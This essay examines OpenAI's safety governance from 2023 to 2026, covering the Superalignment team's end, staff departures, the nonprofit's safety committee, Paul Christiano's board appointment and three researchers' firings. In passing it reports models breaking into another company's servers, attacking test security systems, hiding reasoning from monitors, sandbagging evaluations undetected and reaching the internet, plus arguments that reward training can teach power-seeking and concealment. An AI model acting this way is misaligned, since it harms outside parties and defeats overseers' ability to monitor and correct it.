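When Altman returned in November 2023, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board. Over the following year, the AI safety community also lost its best-known leaders on OpenAI's staff and the team they had built. Yet by late 2026 a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, whose members included Paul Christiano, could halt the release of a model, and independent safety groups had begun to assess models inside the company. The committee is not known to have used this power. When OpenAI slowed down in 2026, the pressure seems to have come mostly from its own researchers and managers, after its models had broken into another company.

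### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike led the team of about 20 people. OpenAI promised them 20% of only the computing power it had secured by that month, to be used over four years. A commenter quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* pointed out that this might be quite little by 2027. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, for example, 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of the total in mid-2026. The promise would have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grew, but the team's members reported getting only a small part of what they were promised.

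Leike resigned in May 2024, at about the same time as Sutskever. In a statement that did not mention Altman, he wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time, he wrote, and had finally reached a "breaking point". He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparation for its next models. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

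Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. This is weak evidence of what he thought, given what he later said about Altman under oath.

OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. A spokesperson told CNN that this would help the company achieve its superalignment goals, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*. The argument has some merit, because a safety researcher who works with the people training a model may affect it more than one in a separate department. But the team's members lost their own leaders and their public claim on OpenAI's computers when they moved.

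### Who left and who stayed

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the best-known estimate of the losses, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. Those who had gone included John Schulman, Jeffrey Wu and Collin Burns. Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures.

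Kokotajlo had resigned that April, so he was partly counting from outside. He counted only people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) reports that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety in a broader sense that May. Hundreds of others had joined since ChatGPT's launch, often from product, sales and marketing jobs, so the AGI safety researchers' share of the staff must have fallen faster than their number.

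He also said that those who remained had lost influence. Communications and lobbying staff, he said, had a growing say over what researchers could publish, which had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and thought "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Some former members of the Superalignment team continued similar projects elsewhere in the company.

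Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's opposition to California's SB 1047 "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". The plan had been to test models for long-term risks, get companies to promise what they would do if a model proved dangerous, and use the results as a template for law. He had therefore believed that he and the company were working towards the same regulation. Someone inside a shared power base would have believed this, though Kokotajlo may have mistaken his own team's plan for the company's. He regretted not leaving sooner but did not regret joining.

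OpenAI's exit agreements make it hard to know how many others felt the same. People who signed promised never to disparage the company and could not reveal that promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign, giving up shares worth 85% of his family's net worth. After the press exposed the terms, Altman promised to fix them. Few people could afford Kokotajlo's choice, so the silence of others who left before then does not show that they were satisfied.

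OpenAI continued to rearrange its safety staff in 2026. Early in the year it broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Joshua Achiam, the team's head, who had publicly criticised the subpoenas to nonprofits, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a top safety and policy executive would leave in July, after several former colleagues had gone to Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

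### What the 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee the month Leike left. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and Altman was a member, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024). That September OpenAI made it an independent board committee that did not include him. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

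Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general, Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer, and Adam D'Angelo. Only Kolter was an AI researcher, and none of them was a leading figure in the AI safety community. But D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, now helped to oversee the safety of OpenAI's models.

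In October 2025 OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control with only 26% of the shares because it has a special right to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time.

After reviewing the plan for a year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Under the California agreement, the committee can require extra safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

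On paper this is a stronger check than Toner and McCauley had. They needed two more votes to do anything, and their main power was to fire the chief executive. The committee can stop one model without firing anyone. A state official can also now enforce a written agreement, whereas in 2023 there was only a general duty to the charity's mission.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the new structure would restrain OpenAI much. The Foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the company's directors, but by one count nine people, including Altman, sat on both boards in September 2026, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Two of them were bank chief executives who had joined that July, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public as soon as 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

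The power to halt a release may also come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, so no release decision could have stopped them. The committee may be able to demand safety measures earlier, since the Foundation says it governs safety practices across all of OpenAI. But the California agreement is much more explicit about releases than about training. The committee would also have to enforce any unpopular decision on the same kind of staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023.

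### Has the committee used its powers?

Nothing public shows the committee halting or delaying a model, though it had several chances to in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August.

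The company credited these delays to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it wrote in 2023 for what to do as its models become more dangerous. Neither OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) nor its *Path to Astra* (2026), published three weeks later, mentions the committee. The committee may have pressed for the delays privately, but the rules already called for them, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in preventing another model from breaking into someone's servers.

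OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, but it was better at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. A cautious committee might have held the model back for that reason, or decided that its better behaviour outweighed the concern. OpenAI has not said whether the committee considered the question.

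Later that month OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns its researchers had raised, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

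These delays are the best evidence that people worried about AI still affect what OpenAI does. Their influence seems to come mainly through the staff. During 2026, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, whose central term came from a member of the safety team. In 2023 the staff had brought Altman back when 700 of them threatened to leave. A chief executive who depends on the same people has to take their safety concerns seriously, although a petition with 394 signatures is a much weaker threat.

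### Why Christiano joined the board

On 9 September 2026, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining it. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and was now a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. He kept that job but agreed to take no part in its work concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

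Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he accepted because he saw a meaningful risk that people would soon lose control of AI permanently. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's guess ranged from several months to several years. Once that happened, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

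He also worried that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing if that earns more reward. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was more than theoretical. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the danger to grow.

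Christiano did not believe that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to make this risk acceptable. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that his decision was "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify.

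A disclaimer like this has limited effect. The Foundation's announcement praised him as "an independent voice", and anyone who sees his name on the board will be a little more inclined to trust the company, whatever he wrote on his own website. Still, few companies have appointed a director who said on the same day that their product might kill most people.

### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo was "sad and disappointed". He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, "to behave in low-integrity ways". He thought the most important lesson of the past decade was how AGI companies had captured so much of AI safety. He believed people could learn it only if they were willing to describe those companies honestly, and that Christiano had in effect agreed not to. Ngo gave up his membership of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers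 in Berkeley, because Christiano's outlook was so influential there.

One reply was that the safety community could divide the work. Some people could give up speaking freely to advise governments and AI companies from within, while others stayed independent and spoke publicly. The commenter believed Christiano had already made that trade when he went to work for the government. Another reader found it crazy that anyone had to choose. Insiders' friends and admirers also tend to go quiet, as Ngo had described in *What just happened?*, which weakens this division of labour.

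Christiano had told readers that he was writing more softly because he was now a director. One reader found this darkly funny in a statement about losing control of the world. Another thought the statement was stark by Christiano's standards, regardless of what he had left out. Both could be right, since he may have become so much more worried that even a softened statement sounded stark.

In the most concrete exchange, a reader asked Christiano whether he had signed an exit agreement in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the standard one and had never said so in public. He explained at length how this came about, added that he now owned no OpenAI shares, and disputed the reader's account of what the agreement meant. The person who had worried that the agreement made him less likely to blow the whistle found his explanation "pretty reasonable". Still, Christiano, one of the field's most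 trusted researchers, had gone five years without telling the public that he had promised not to disparage OpenAI. The agreement's secrecy terms partly explain his silence, and are a good example of what Ngo was complaining about.

Others objected to Ngo's manner. One commenter complained that he and several other critics had begun blaming a vaguely defined tribe for its moral failings, with little pushback. In this case, though, Ngo had named a person and a mechanism. He had not shown that Christiano would behave on the board the way Ngo thought they both had as employees. A staff researcher depends on OpenAI for a salary and perhaps a fortune. Christiano appears to depend on it for neither, although he could still become reluctant to lose his access.

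### Three fired researchers write to the committee

Christiano's committee faced a test within a month. At the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three appealed to the committee and two other oversight groups, writing that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders.

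Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the break-in. He said on social media that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

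OpenAI denied that it had fired the three safety researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear breaches of its rules on handling information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI had also fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information.

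If OpenAI and the safety community still shared a power base, it would be normal for a safety researcher to talk freely to METR, but a company guarding its secrets would treat METR like any other outside organisation. Korbak and his colleagues seem to have assumed the shared arrangement still held, and said that OpenAI had encouraged it until that week.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to drop METR, but that did not happen. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire became the first outsiders to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. Altman had publicly promised this kind of access on 12 September, three days after Christiano's appointment, but no public evidence connects the promise to the appointment.

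### Karnofsky's seat and Christiano's

OpenAI had far less to gain financially from Christiano than from Karnofsky, who came with a $30 million grant. It also gave up less.

| | Karnofsky, 2017 | Christiano, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What OpenAI got** | Money, and the visible support of the largest EA-linked funder | The expertise and reputation of a leading alignment researcher, soon after a serious incident |
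| **What OpenAI gave** | One of six votes by the end of the year, on the only board that mattered | About one vote in 11 on the Foundation's board, a committee seat, and no vote on the company's board |
| **What the safety side gave** | The grant and much of Karnofsky's time | Some of Christiano's freedom to speak, and his work evaluating models for the government |
| **Endorsement** | Open Philanthropy called the grant a partnership | Christiano said he was not endorsing OpenAI |
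| **Outside enforcement** | A general legal duty to the charity's mission | Agreements with two attorneys general |

In 2017 OpenAI still needed donors, so Open Philanthropy could at least have declined to renew its grant. Christiano's only comparable leverage is his reputation. If he resigned and explained why, he could embarrass OpenAI just as it was trying to sell shares to the public, and regulators would listen to him. The threat works only if he is willing to resign.

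The clearest sign of influence would be a delay that OpenAI's own rules did not require. Under the California agreement, the committee can stop a model that has passed every internal threshold, and doing so would show it overruling the company. A delay like those of August 2026 would be much weaker evidence, because the Preparedness Framework already required it. The committee could also gain power over training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. If Christiano and his colleagues could reject that documentation, they would have power at the stage when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

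Co-optation would be harder to detect. A co-opted Christiano might say less in public each year while OpenAI went on as before, but a director who was winning arguments in private might be just as quiet. The public had the same difficulty judging Karnofsky's time on the board. Christiano has at least asked for a test that doesn't rely on his word. METR and the other assessors could supply much of the evidence for that test, provided OpenAI lets them publish findings it dislikes.
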